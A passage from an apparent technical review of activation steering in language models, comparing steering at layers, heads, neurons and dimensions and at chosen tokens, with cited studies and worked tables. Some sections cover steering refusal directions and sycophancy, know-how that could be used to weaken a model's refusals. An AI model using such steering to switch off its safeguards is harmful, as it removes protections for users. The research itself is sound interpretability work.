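Shih and colleagues measured the difference on two word tasks: turning verbs into the past tense with Qwen, and translating English into Spanish with Llama. They built their steering vector by averaging the outputs of heads that had scored well in patching tests. They started from prompts whose examples had mismatched answers and tried to restore the correct task by changing the residual stream at the last prompt token. For reference, they also replaced the residual stream at that token, in a chosen layer and every later one, with its value from a prompt with correct examples.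 This replacement made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table gives the effect of each single-layer change as a share of the replacement's effect.

| Change at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the steering vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
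| Add the steering vector at its usual size | 54% | 82% |

At its usual size, the vector was 77 times as large as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. Steering thus succeeded at a layer where the model's own activation for the task did almost nothing. This may be because later layers still read the mismatched examples at earlier tokens, and only a very large change outweighs them. The researchers chose one task and layer per model because steering was strong there, so these ratios may not be typical.

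In Qwen, three other structured directions of the same size had effects of 61% to 67%, more than the task's own vector, while a random direction had an effect of 18%. Steering at a layer may therefore work partly because the added vector is very large. If so, we can learn little from its success about what the model normally does at that layer. In Llama, the comparison directions had little or no useful effect.

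Something similar, though less extreme, happens with diffuse behaviours. Steering the top 10% of Qwen's heads, ranked by activation patching, never produced verse when the difference in means was applied at α = 1, the average natural change. Steering the same heads at α = 7 succeeded 82% of the time. These heads evidently do not carry enough of the instruction to produce verse on their own, and stronger steering compensates by exaggerating the part they do carry.

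GCM's results at α = 1, a natural steering strength, give some support to localisation. Steering the top half of Qwen's heads by causal ranking produced verse in 46% of responses, compared with 2% for a random half. Steering the top half by a correlational ranking, which used probes, produced verse in 52%. The choice of heads therefore mattered, but the causal ranking had no advantage over the correlational one. These results come from one model and one random draw of heads.

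Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that steering almost always creates states no prompt can produce. A model accepts a finite number of prompts up to its length limit, so prompts can produce only a finite set of activations at a given layer, within a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these activations almost never gives exactly another one, just as adding a randomly drawn real number to a whole number almost never gives another whole number.

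The proof covers difference-in-means vectors built from at least two prompts on each side. It assumes that the network's functions are smooth and that training began from random weights. Someone could still design a vector that makes the steered activation exactly match a natural one at one token, but at the next token the steered activation would almost certainly not match a natural one.

The theorem alone is a weak objection to steering because it concerns only exact matches. A steered activation that differed from a natural one only in the tenth decimal place would count as unreachable, yet the model would almost certainly write the same text. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work, but their experiments suggest that the differences are not tiny, at least in three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. They tried to recover a prompt from steered activations by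 testing every token in the vocabulary, and found no match even at the first position. The closest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, so steering had moved the activations away from that prompt without bringing them near a different one.

Patching isn't entirely natural either. After GCM patches one head, the residual stream combines that head's contribution from the verse prompt with everything else from the prose prompt, and probably no single prompt produces that mixture. But each part is at least a value the later layers could receive in normal use. With a large α, even the separate parts may be unlike anything that occurred in training. A patching score can therefore accurately describe normal operation but poorly predict what happens at ten times the normal size.

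### Trying a small push first

If the problem is that localisation and steering use different interventions, one remedy is to forecast the effects of steering from those of weaker steering. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictive Memory Localization* on 3,000 questions about facts and reasoning. For each question, they built vectors to separate the right answer from a wrong one and added them at one of two layers. They used the effects of steering at strength 0.1, in both directions, to forecast the effects at 0.25 and 0.5.

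They compared these forecasts with ones based on static localisation, which takes measurements without changing the model's run, such as how well the activations separate the two answers. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B on 500 of the questions. Each figure is the chance that the forecast ranks a case where the effect occurred above one where it did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Effect of the stronger push | Basic information only | With static localisation | With the small push as well |
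|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the right answer less likely | 0.630 | 0.606 | 0.846 |
| Makes the right answer more likely | 0.605 | 0.610 | 0.853 |
| Harms answers to related questions | 0.577 | 0.568 | 0.840 |

Static localisation added almost nothing to the forecasts, while the small push greatly improved all of them. Two other models, of 2 and 3 billion parameters, gave similar results. Part of the improvement is unsurprising, because a push that moves an answer slightly will often move it further at 2.5 or 5 times the strength. The trial is useful in practice because it takes little compute. In a test on 100 questions, a program that chose the strength for each case, or decided not to steer, needed fewer than three runs on average, compared with 26 for a full scan of strengths.

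The static measurements resemble probing much more than GCM's patching, so this is not evidence that GCM's scores are useless. GCM is closer to the small push, because as a push shrinks, its effect per unit of strength approaches the gradient, which attribution patching uses. GCM's main omission is that it never tests the selected heads together. This is serious because Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that interactions between components already affect the individual scores.

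A trial of the whole set would be easy to add. For verse, a researcher could steer the top 5% of heads at α = 1 and measure how much this raises the log-probability of the recorded poems relative to the prose answers. The judge would detect no verse at that strength, but the log-probabilities could still separate good sets from bad ones. With 50 pairs, each candidate set would need 50 runs like the patched ones, with no text generated. But such a trial could not show where steering begins to ruin the response. Steering all of Qwen's heads towards refusal nearly always worked at α = 1 and hardly ever at α = 2, and a trial at a lower strength might well have missed that collapse.

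The steering effects that Jing and colleagues found were also small and limited to the probabilities of predetermined answers. Their best vectors shifted the target answer's probability by more than a set threshold in 13.1% of cases, compared with 9.5% for random vectors. When the models wrote freely, steering sometimes changed the text but did not reliably correct wrong answers.

### From short answers to long responses

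Most of this evidence comes from outputs of a single token or a few words. Agarwal and colleagues judged success at the sign itself, because full solutions were about 4,000 characters long and often stopped without a usable final answer under strong steering. Nadaf's tasks allowed at most ten new tokens, and the facts in Hase and colleagues' study were short completions.

These results are enough to reject a general rule that locating something shows where to steer it. The failure rates may not carry over to long responses, which could be easier or harder to steer. A crude intervention might succeed more often when the goal is verse, because any competent poem counts, while a sign has only one correct value. But the intervention must also leave dozens or hundreds of tokens fluent and relevant, which flipping a sign does not test.

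*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* offers more direct evidence, because it deals with sycophancy. In this 2026 study, steering along one direction at layer 15, across all prompt tokens, closed 54.5% of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour on 300 new questions. Yet a map of the connections that produce the model's value along that direction needed 16,451 of them to pass an 85% test of faithfulness. A single vector at one layer could substantially change a behaviour with so many sources because the residual stream at each layer sums the outputs of many earlier components. Someone who looked only for a few responsible heads could wrongly conclude that such a behaviour was too spread out to steer.

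## Should steering act on layers, heads, neurons or single dimensions?

A vector added to the residual stream can reproduce the combined output of many components, so steering may not need to act on anything smaller. Researchers who steer heads, neurons or single dimensions hope to produce the same behaviour with less effect on the model's other behaviour. Most comparisons between these levels make it hard to tell whether they succeed, because they also vary the steering strength, the number of layers steered or how the vector is built.

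### What a change at each level reaches

When steering adds a vector to the residual stream at some layer, the vector becomes part of every later layer's input at that token position. It feeds into the queries, keys and values of later heads, the neurons of later MLPs and finally the token scores. Since layers only add to the stream, the vector stays there unless a later component cancels it.

A change to an attention head passes through the head's output matrix before it reaches the residual stream. If the stream has three dimensions and the matrix turns the head's two numbers (a, b) into (a, b, a + b), then steering the head by (3, 1) adds (3, 1, 4) to the stream, and no change to this head could add (0, 0, 1). Steering a head can therefore push the stream only in certain directions, but whatever it adds reaches the later layers just as a direct change to the stream would.

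A neuron allows only one direction, because steering can change only how much of its fixed vector it adds. A single dimension of a head's output works the same way, with one column of the output matrix as its fixed vector. In LLaMA2-7B, the options are:

| What the researcher changes | What this adds to the residual stream | Values to choose |
|---|---|---|
| The residual stream | Any vector | 4,096 |
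| One attention head | Any vector its output matrix can produce | 128 |
| One neuron | A multiple of the neuron's fixed vector | 1 |
| One dimension of a head's output | A multiple of one column of the output matrix | 1 |

Adding fixed vectors to several heads in one layer has the same effect as adding the sum of their contributions to the residual stream just after the layer's attention step. Choosing heads within a layer therefore amounts to choosing a direction. The match is only approximate in models such as OLMo 2, which rescale the attention output before adding it to the residual stream. Steering heads in different layers also spreads the change across those layers. If a head's output is overwritten instead of having a fixed vector added to it, the size of the change depends on what the head would have added.

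A single dimension of a head's output has no obvious meaning of its own. Rotating the head's 128 dimensions into one another and reversing the rotation in the output matrix would not change the model's text. Mixing neurons would change the model, because each neuron passes through its own nonlinear function. This is a reason to expect neurons to be more meaningful units, although training may still favour particular dimensions of a head's output.

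### How a change to the residual stream takes effect

In an attention head, the queries and keys (the QK circuit) determine which tokens the head reads, and the values and output matrix (the OV circuit) determine what it copies from them. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested which circuit steering depends on, using refusal vectors in three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They added the vector to the residual stream from one middle layer, at every token of the prompt and the response. They then repeated the steering with every attention weight held at its unsteered value, so that heads could copy different content but not from different tokens. Performance dropped by only 8.83% across the three models.

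The arithmetic of attention may explain this. Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and their values are (2, 0) and (0, 1). The mixture is (1.4, 0.3). If steering adds (1, 1) to both values, the mixture becomes (2.4, 1.3), a change of (1, 1). Any other weights would give the same change, because they sum to one. A vector added at every token therefore contributes the same amount to the head's output whatever the weights, apart from the rescaling that models apply before each head reads the stream. If steering acted on only one prompt token, its effect on later tokens would depend on how much weight they gave that token, and freezing the weights might weaken the effect more.

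To trace the route, Cheng and colleagues extended attribution patching to whole responses. They ran the steered and unsteered models over the same recorded text and looked at the positions where their predicted next tokens differed. They then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference. They averaged the gradient over ten steering strengths between zero and full, which should reduce the error from the method's linear approximation.

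The researchers then kept only the highest-scoring connections and set the rest to their unsteered values. Suppose the steered model's preferred token trails by 2 logits without steering, leads by 8 with full steering, and leads by 6.5 with only the selected connections. Those connections have recovered 8.5 of the 10 logits that full steering adds, or 85%. Reaching 85% took 900 of 8,790 connections in Gemma 2 2B, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama 3.2 3B and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen 3 8B. In the models where they tried it, a random set twice as large recovered less than 10%.

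The strongest connections led into values, MLPs and the final matrix that produces token scores, with almost none leading into queries or keys. This supports steering the outputs of heads, as GCM does, because leaving each steered head's own attention weights unchanged seems to lose little. But GCM ranks only heads, so it would miss any part of the effect that runs through MLPs.

The route also seems to depend more on the layer than on the exact vector. In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues compared the difference in means with two trained vectors at the same layer. The cosine similarity between the vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was only 0.10 to 0.42, but their sets of important connections overlapped by about 90% or more, and one vector's set worked well for another. The researchers did not compare layers in this way. Refusal also often shows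 in the first few words, so verse might take a more scattered route.

### Heads, MLPs and the residual stream on one task

Genadi and colleagues compared the three levels by testing whether a model abandons a correct factual answer when the user expresses doubt. At each level, they trained probes to detect these reversals and used the probes' directions as steering vectors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after the user's challenge. Before the challenge, the unsteered models were right about 52% of the time.

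| Method | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 42.6 | 37.2 |
| An instruction to stay truthful | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| Random vector, heads | 42.7 | 39.0 |
| Random vector, MLP | 45.1 | 42.0 |
| Probe vector, heads | 53.6 | 49.3 |
| Probe vector, MLP | 39.6 | 39.8 |
| Probe vector, residual stream | 46.9 | 39.0 |

Steering heads worked best in both models, and the probe vector for MLPs did worse than a random vector. Choosing where to steer by probe accuracy would have favoured the residual stream, where the best probe in Gemma was right 99.6% of the time. But in Llama, steering heads beat the simple instruction by only 1.1 points. The accuracies differ by multiples of about 0.6 points, which suggests a test set of about 164 questions, so steering heads probably produced only two more correct answers than the instruction.

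The comparison also gives heads an advantage, because Genadi and colleagues searched over both the number of heads and the strength, and the chosen heads could lie in several layers. They chose the strengths for the MLPs and residual stream after steering individual layers, where changing the strength α had erratic effects. A probe's direction is also chosen to separate two groups of activations, so it may be a poor direction for steering. Panickssery and colleagues shifted all seven of their behaviours by adding differences in means to the residual stream, so the weak residual-stream result here does not hold generally.

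### Steering selected dimensions

The argument for steering single dimensions instead of whole heads is that a head's output mixes useful and harmful dimensions. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, illustrated this with one attention head in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, using a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ. Without steering, the model answered 70.52% of the questions correctly. Steering the whole head raised this to 71.56% with Inference-Time Intervention and to 73.70% with a newer method that adapts to the input. The researchers then tried one in every four dimensions, steering each on its own. Some lowered accuracy and others raised it, with dimension 84 alone giving 74.53%. Steering four helpful dimensions together raised accuracy further, but adding two harmful ones reduced the gain.

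The best dimension's lead is probably somewhat overstated, since it is the highest of 32 results. Dimension 84 also has quite a narrow effect. In the paper's example, pushing it raises the score of "yes" and lowers that of "no". If the unsteered model answers "no" too often, a general push towards "yes" would raise accuracy without making the model better at telling which questions should be answered "yes". Verse has no single token whose score could be raised in the same way.

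Trying every dimension would take too long, so Feng and colleagues' method, AUSteer, ranks them. For each contrastive pair, it records whether a dimension's value is higher or lower in the good example. The dimension's score is the share of pairs with the more common result. In the invented verse activations used earlier to illustrate the difference in means, the first dimension rose in all three pairs and scores 1, while the second rose in two of three and scores 0.67. Like probe accuracy, this score doesn't reflect the size of the difference.

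AUSteer then multiplies each chosen dimension instead of adding a fixed amount:

x′ = x + γx

Here γ is α times the score, with a minus sign if the dimension is usually lower in the good examples. A dimension with a value of 2, a score of 1 and α = 1 becomes 4, while one with a value of 0 stays at 0. The rule steers the wrong way when activations are negative. Suppose a dimension averages −1 with the behaviour and −2 without it. γ is positive because the average is higher with the behaviour, so steering turns −2 into −4, further from the target of −1.

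Feng and colleagues report that AUSteer, which steers at most 100 dimensions, outperformed methods that steer hundreds or thousands on commonsense reasoning, maths and open-ended generation. AUSteer changes both which dimensions are steered and how they are steered, so its advantage may come partly from adjusting the strength to the current activation. Multiplying every dimension in the same way, and adding fixed amounts to only the selected dimensions, would separate the effect of the selection from that of the steering rule.

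Doan and colleagues used a method called CAS-BiPO, which learns during training which dimensions to steer, with a penalty that favours using few. On four behaviours, it nearly matched the effect of steering every dimension. With this method, 94.3% of the steering effect came from 26.7% of the dimensions, so many of the others seem dispensable.

Cheng and colleagues removed up to 85–96% of the dimensions from refusal vectors while keeping most of their performance. In a vector of 3,000 numbers, that would leave between 120 and 450. The different kinds of vector also shared a subset of important dimensions.

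Part of this sparsity follows from arithmetic. If a vector's numbers follow a bell curve, the largest tenth in magnitude hold about 44% of its squared length. A vector that keeps only those numbers has a cosine similarity of about 0.66 to the original, so once scaled back to full length it would push about two thirds as far in the original direction. A sparse vector that still steers therefore does not show that the model stores the behaviour in a few dimensions. The agreement between differently built vectors is better evidence that it does.

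### Neurons as ready-made steering vectors

Each neuron already has a vector, so a researcher could steer with that instead of building one from contrastive pairs. This is useful only if the vector has a consistent meaning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's Fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" in response to seemingly unrelated prompts, some about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and others about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

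In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons' vectors for steering. A Claude agent or a similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of them, and a tool for interpreting their output vectors. The method needs no labelled examples or further training, and it worked about as well as the trained steering methods used as a baseline.

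For verse or criticism, such a search could find candidates that GCM leaves out. But descriptions of single neurons may not cover a property like the arrangement of lines, so a researcher would still have to judge whole responses.

A single neuron's vector can change a whole response if the push is large enough. The Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* tests all 442,368 of the model's MLP neurons, pushing each one up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model gave an identity other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus.

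The pushes were 0.5 to 1.25 times the typical length of the entire residual stream, far more than most neurons would ever add. Random directions of the same length would be a useful control, because some of these identities may come from the size of the push rather than from anything the neuron represents.

### Repetitive looping in a small Qwen model

A recent attempt to stop a model from repeating itself brings these levels together. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, often repeats the same few lines instead of finishing its reasoning. This looping is diffuse because no single token marks it, although a simple program can detect the repetition. On MATH-500, 93% of the model's answers reached the 32,768-token limit.

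In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the model's maths without gradients. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, which raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1% and roughly tripled the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The share of answers that reached the token limit fell to 33.1%.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the edit from Astra's logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. It took the difference between the average residual streams of the two versions and scaled it to length 1, giving a loop direction u. It then edited the fixed vectors of MLP neurons in layers 15 and 19. A neuron's vector w became

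w′ = w − α(u · w)u

where u · w measures how far w points along u. Take u = (1, 0) and w = (2, 1). At α = 1 the edited vector is (0, 1), which no longer pushes towards looping. At α = 6 it is (−10, 1), which pushes strongly away from looping whenever the neuron is active.

Astra tried several versions on practice problems:

| Edit in layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | About 9% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
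| All neurons, α = 1 | 33% |
| All neurons, α = 2 | 43% |
| All neurons, α = 3 | 48% |
| 64 neurons per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The comparison with the random direction shows that u matters. Whether selecting neurons helps is less clear, because the narrower edit also used twice the highest strength used in the other rows. The figures come from different batches of problems, so some of the variation is chance.

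Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, show that the edit amounts to activation steering. If a is the list of neuron activations at some token, the edited MLP changes the residual stream x to

x′ = x + (s · a)u

where s contains −α(u · w) for each edited neuron and 0 for the others. In the example above, s is −12. If the neuron's activation is 0.1 during productive reasoning and 1 during a loop, the push along u is −1.2 in the first case and −12 in the second. The direction is always the same, but the strength depends on the context. The usual formula would push equally hard at both tokens.

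Astra needed 15 minutes to find u and about eight hours to choose the neurons and the strength. Barry replaced the long search with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities. It looks for the smallest s that pushes hard on looping tokens and hardly at all on productive ones. It used only eight neurons per layer:

| Edit | Neurons changed | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
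|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.1 | 7.0 | 22.9 |
| Astra's | 128 | 68.2 | 50.9 | 61.9 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16 | 69.6 | 51.7 | 59.7 |
| Linear program, direction from Qwen's own text | 16 | 65.4 | 47.8 | 60.4 |

Sixteen neurons were therefore enough to control a failure that can run for thousands of tokens, but they mainly supply the strength, because the direction comes from the residual stream. Barry also reports that a steering vector has the same effect, which suggests that the loops can be stopped without editing particular neurons. Wang and colleagues got better results than Astra's edit by training s while keeping the direction fixed, so it may be possible to improve how the strength responds to context.

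The two analyses differ somewhat on where the direction should come from. Wang and colleagues found Astra's short invented texts substantially more effective than Qwen's own responses. In Barry's test, steering with a direction from Qwen's own text lowered scores by only about four points on each maths set and raised the IFEval score slightly. Barry labelled tokens within each response as looping or productive, which may have made Qwen's own text more useful.

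Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra used Python and could run Qwen on up to 50 batches of problems, and that the same attempt failed on Gemma 3 270M. Barry notes that this Gemma model rarely loops. The edit let Qwen use an ability that looping had blocked, but Gemma had no such obstacle to remove. Qwen's gain in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well similar steering would produce a new style.

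### One layer or many

Steering at more layers with the same α also increases the total strength, because the residual stream accumulates additions. Adding the same vector at ten layers leaves up to ten copies in the stream by the end, ignoring how later layers respond.

Steering with a separate vector at each layer can also apply the same change twice. Suppose the difference between activations on verse and prose prompts has a size of 1 after layer 10 and 3 after layer 20, because the layers in between amplify it. Steering at layer 10 may already produce much of the difference at layer 20. If steering then adds the full 3 at layer 20, the total could approach 6. One remedy is to compute the layer 20 vector while steering at layer 10 is active, so that it adds only the rest of the difference.

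Genadi and colleagues varied the number of steered MLP layers in Llama 3.2 while keeping α at −10. Steering one layer raised accuracy after the user's challenge from 37.2% to 41.5%. Steering two raised it to 38.4%, and steering four lowered it to 36.0%. Accuracy before the challenge also fell, from 51.8% with one layer to 41.5% with four, and some of the text became incoherent. The same α is therefore too strong at four layers, but we can't tell from these results whether four layers at a quarter of the strength would beat one.

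Tallini and colleagues came closer to controlling for this. LocUS made a change of the same total size as all-layer steering but concentrated it on a few dozen heads, and it usually worked better. Those heads could still lie in several layers, so the result is better evidence for steering a small set of components than for steering a single layer. Astra's edit used two layers, and Barry's linear program reused them, so neither shows whether both were necessary. Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors worked from one layer, which makes a single well-chosen layer a sensible starting point.

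### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Values of α are not comparable across levels, but all the changes end up in the residual stream, so researchers can measure the total length of what each method adds there. Changes of equal length can still have different effects. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors specifically to produce such effects, so ordinary ones may behave better, but they show why combinations of vectors need to be tested directly.

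It is safer to tune each level separately, with the same number of trials, and compare how much of the behaviour each produces for the same loss of fluency and relevance. Every level should also use the same contrastive pairs, token positions and method for computing the vector. A random control at each level, with the same number of units and total vector length, would show how much the choice of units contributes.

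For verse, a researcher could start with one layer of one model, steering the full residual stream, then the outputs of selected heads, then selected neurons. A judge would assess the complete responses. Within one layer, these options differ only in direction, as long as the strength stays constant across contexts. The researcher could then spread the same total change over several layers, and finally let the strength vary with the activations, as in the looping case. Changing one thing at a time would show whether any advantage comes from the direction, the number of layers or the varying strength.

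## At which tokens should steering act?

A researcher who has chosen a layer and a vector still has to decide where in the text to add it. The push can go into the prompt, the opening of the response, every token the model writes, or only some of them. For a diffuse behaviour the effect has to last through the whole response without ruining it, and the four options differ in what keeps it going:

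| Where steering acts | Direct push on the token being processed | Steered tokens in the KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | None once the response has begun | A fixed number |
| Opening of the response | Stops after the opening | A fixed number |
| Every generated token | Always | Grows with the response |
| Selected generated tokens | Sometimes | Grows more slowly |

A method's description can leave unclear which of these options it uses. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) steers "the final token position" at every layer. In a single run over a prompt, that means one token. If steering is repeated at each generation step, it means the last prompt token and then every generated token, since each new token is in the final position when the model processes it. The paper does not search for a better subset of positions, because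 such a search is combinatorial (a 128-token response has about 3 × 10³⁸ subsets) and existing choices are largely heuristic.

### How a push outlasts its token

Steering at one token affects later tokens through the altered keys and values in the cache. If it also changes the next word the model writes, that word becomes input to the first layer and affects every layer from then on. Copying the text into a new conversation without steering would keep the changed words but lose the altered keys and values.

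The contribution of the cache depends on how much attention goes to steered tokens. Take a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the text so far, a prompt of 20 tokens, and steering that adds 1 to one coordinate of each steered token's value. The head's output then shifts by these amounts:

| Tokens written so far | Steering the prompt only | Steering every generated token |
|---|---|---|
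| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 180 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Real heads spread their attention unevenly, but the example suggests why a push confined to the prompt may fade as the response grows, so that the behaviour continues only through the text already generated. A push at every generated token has a stronger effect over time at the same α. In this example the effect can never exceed 1, because the attention weights sum to one. In a real network it may exceed 1, because each steered token also picks up the effects of steering earlier tokens.

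Belitsky and colleagues avoid this build-up by editing the cache only once, after the model has processed the prompt. They change the stored keys and values at one position in every layer. In the example, an edit of the same size would have only a twentieth of the effect shown in the middle column, because it changes one token instead of 20. Both effects would fade at the same rate as the response grows. For a long response, the method probably relies on the early text to sustain the behaviour.

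### Steering a random share of the tokens

*A Coin Flip Per Token* tests whether steering every token is necessary. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents an activation as a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. They found the ten features that differed most between texts with and without the target behaviour, combined their directions into one steering vector, and added that vector at each token with probability p.

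Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B were steered to continue toxic text less toxically, and to continue neutral text in a fearful or sad way. Trained classifiers scored the continuations, which were up to 128 tokens long. In Llama, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity from steering all of them. More tokens had to be steered for the emotions, where steering 70% kept over 75% of the effect.

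Sparse steering worked much less well for fear in Gemma. Steering about half the tokens raised the probability of fear by 0.108, compared with 0.251 when steering 87% of them, so the effect shrank by at least as large a proportion as the number of steered tokens. Sparse steering keeps most of the effect for toxicity in both models, but not for every behaviour.

These comparisons put sparse steering at a disadvantage, because the researchers set α to suit steering at every token and then kept it fixed. When they tuned α separately for each share of tokens steered in the fear experiments, the best value tended to rise as the share fell. Attention may partly explain this, because for a head that attends evenly, steering half the tokens at 2α shifts the output by as much as steering all of them at α.

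Perplexity and repetition both rose with the share of tokens steered. Since α was fixed here too, this shows that less steering does less damage, but steering every token more weakly might also reduce the damage. A fairer test would tune α separately for steering some tokens and steering all of them, then compare their effects at equal fluency. The results also depend on three safeguards: rescaling each steered activation to its original length, capping its component along the steering vector, and penalising repeated words. In a test on Gemma, perplexity was about 82 without these safeguards and 30 with them.

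### Choosing the tokens

If only some tokens are steered, choosing them well might work better than choosing them at random. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Token, Right Time* with the same two models and three targets. They varied only the rule for picking tokens, and kept the vector, the strength and the intended share of steered tokens fixed. Every rule steered within four percentage points of its intended share.

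One of their rules, CFP, measures how far the activation at each token already points along the steering vector, and steers the tokens that fall below a threshold. Another, CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account. Write s for the current token's alignment with the behaviour, in standard deviations above its typical level. The rule aims for 0.75, so the shortfall is e = 0.75 − s. It keeps a running average of the shortfall and sets the probability of steering from both:

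new average = 0.8 × old average + 0.2 × e

probability = p₀ + e + 0.2 × new average

Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1, and the researchers tune p₀ so that the intended share of tokens is steered. Suppose p₀ = 0 and a token has s = 0.25, which gives e = 0.5. If the earlier tokens were on target, the new average is 0.1 and the probability is 0.52. If the shortfall has lasted for many tokens, the average approaches 0.5 and the probability approaches 0.60. Steering is therefore slightly more likely when a shortfall lasts than when it is brief.

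With the smallest shares of tokens steered, both rules shifted behaviour two to three times as much as choosing tokens at random. With about half the tokens steered, CLABS had 89% to 92% of full steering's effect on fear and sadness. The choice of tokens also affected quality. The researchers steered Gemma while it answered 200 everyday instructions in up to 256 tokens, and asked GPT-5-mini whether it preferred the steered or unsteered answer. A win rate above 50% favours the steered answers.

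| Tokens steered | Perplexity, less toxic | Win rate, less toxic | Perplexity, fear | Win rate, fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – | 23.0 | – |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% | 48.6 | 38.4% |
| Random half | 30.2 | 50.1% | 33.1 | 40.7% |
| Half, chosen by CFP | 24.5 | 57.1% | 27.1 | 46.9% |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% | 25.4 | 44.6% |

Memory adds less than choosing which tokens to steer. In a test with responses of up to 64 tokens, steering a random half of the tokens lowered the toxicity score by 0.12. Choosing tokens by the current shortfall alone lowered it by 0.21, and adding the running average increased the reduction to 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across repeated runs. The value of choosing tokens varies with the set-up. *A Coin Flip Per Token* reported a 0.24 reduction from steering a random half, with the same model and target but longer responses and a different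 autoencoder.

Steering where the model was uncertain about its next token worked poorly when few tokens could be steered. This is weaker evidence against the idea than it seems, because the steering came one token late. The model's uncertainty about a token is known only at the end of the forward pass that predicts it, so a method that runs the model once per token can affect only the token after.

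Both CFP and CLABS need a direction that indicates, token by token, whether the behaviour is present. Toxicity and fear suit them because individual words can be toxic or fearful. In a critical response to a haiku, CFP might steer most strongly at courteous phrases that belong in a well-written critique, such as "a lovely sentiment". CLABS would steer these phrases only slightly less, because its probability depends mostly on the current token.

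Prompts can also suggest which tokens to steer. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had a model answer under an instruction to be sycophantic, then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gives the instruction's effect at each token. In Llama 3.2 3B, this effect was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas constant steering applies the same strength at every token.

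They trained a form of steering to imitate this pattern:

h′ = h + αλv, where λ = max(0, w · h + b)

Training sets v, w and b. If w · h + b is 2 at one token and −1 at the next, steering adds 2αv at the first token and nothing at the second. This method outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks of long-form writing, especially when the comparison required coherent text. But training also improves the vector v, so the gain may not come entirely from timing. To isolate the effect of timing, a researcher could keep the trained v and replace the per-token strength λ with its average.

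### Are the first few words enough?

If the opening of a response settles the rest, steering could stop after it. *A Coin Flip Per Token* includes a relevant test, in which one coin flip per response decides whether to steer its first 32 or 64 tokens. The reported averages include responses that received no steering. Dividing them by the share of responses steered gives an estimate of the effect when steering is on. For Gemma, using the runs that steered 90% of responses, the estimates are:

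| Tokens steered | Share of tokens | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in probability of fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 32 | 30% | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| First 64 | 59% | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Random selection | 87% | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Steering the first 32 tokens reduced toxicity as much as steering nearly all of them, and extending the window to 64 tokens didn't reduce it further. (Runs that steered fewer responses give slightly lower estimates for both windows, 0.20 to 0.23.) For fear, doubling the window nearly doubled the effect. A clean opening may be enough to make a clean continuation likely, while a fearful text needs new frightening material as it goes on. Toxicity may also have already been as low as it could go.

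Some matters of style and format are settled even sooner. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked the models to reason in capitals, in Spanish or in leetspeak (which replaces letters with digits), to number each sentence, or to begin or end each sentence with a set marker. The models mostly failed, usually at the first word. Qwen3-32B's probability of beginning with "Okay" was 99.89% without such an instruction and 99.40% with one.

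Supplying a single token from a compliant example substantially improved compliance in the text that followed, while further tokens, up to 64, added less. Even banning "Okay" and "Alright" as the first word raised average compliance from 0.078 to 0.254 in Qwen3-32B and from 0.029 to 0.225 in OLMo-3.1-32B, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average covers eight tasks, six of them about style or format. When the prompt also included an example, compliance rose to 0.490 in Qwen and 0.374 in OLMo.

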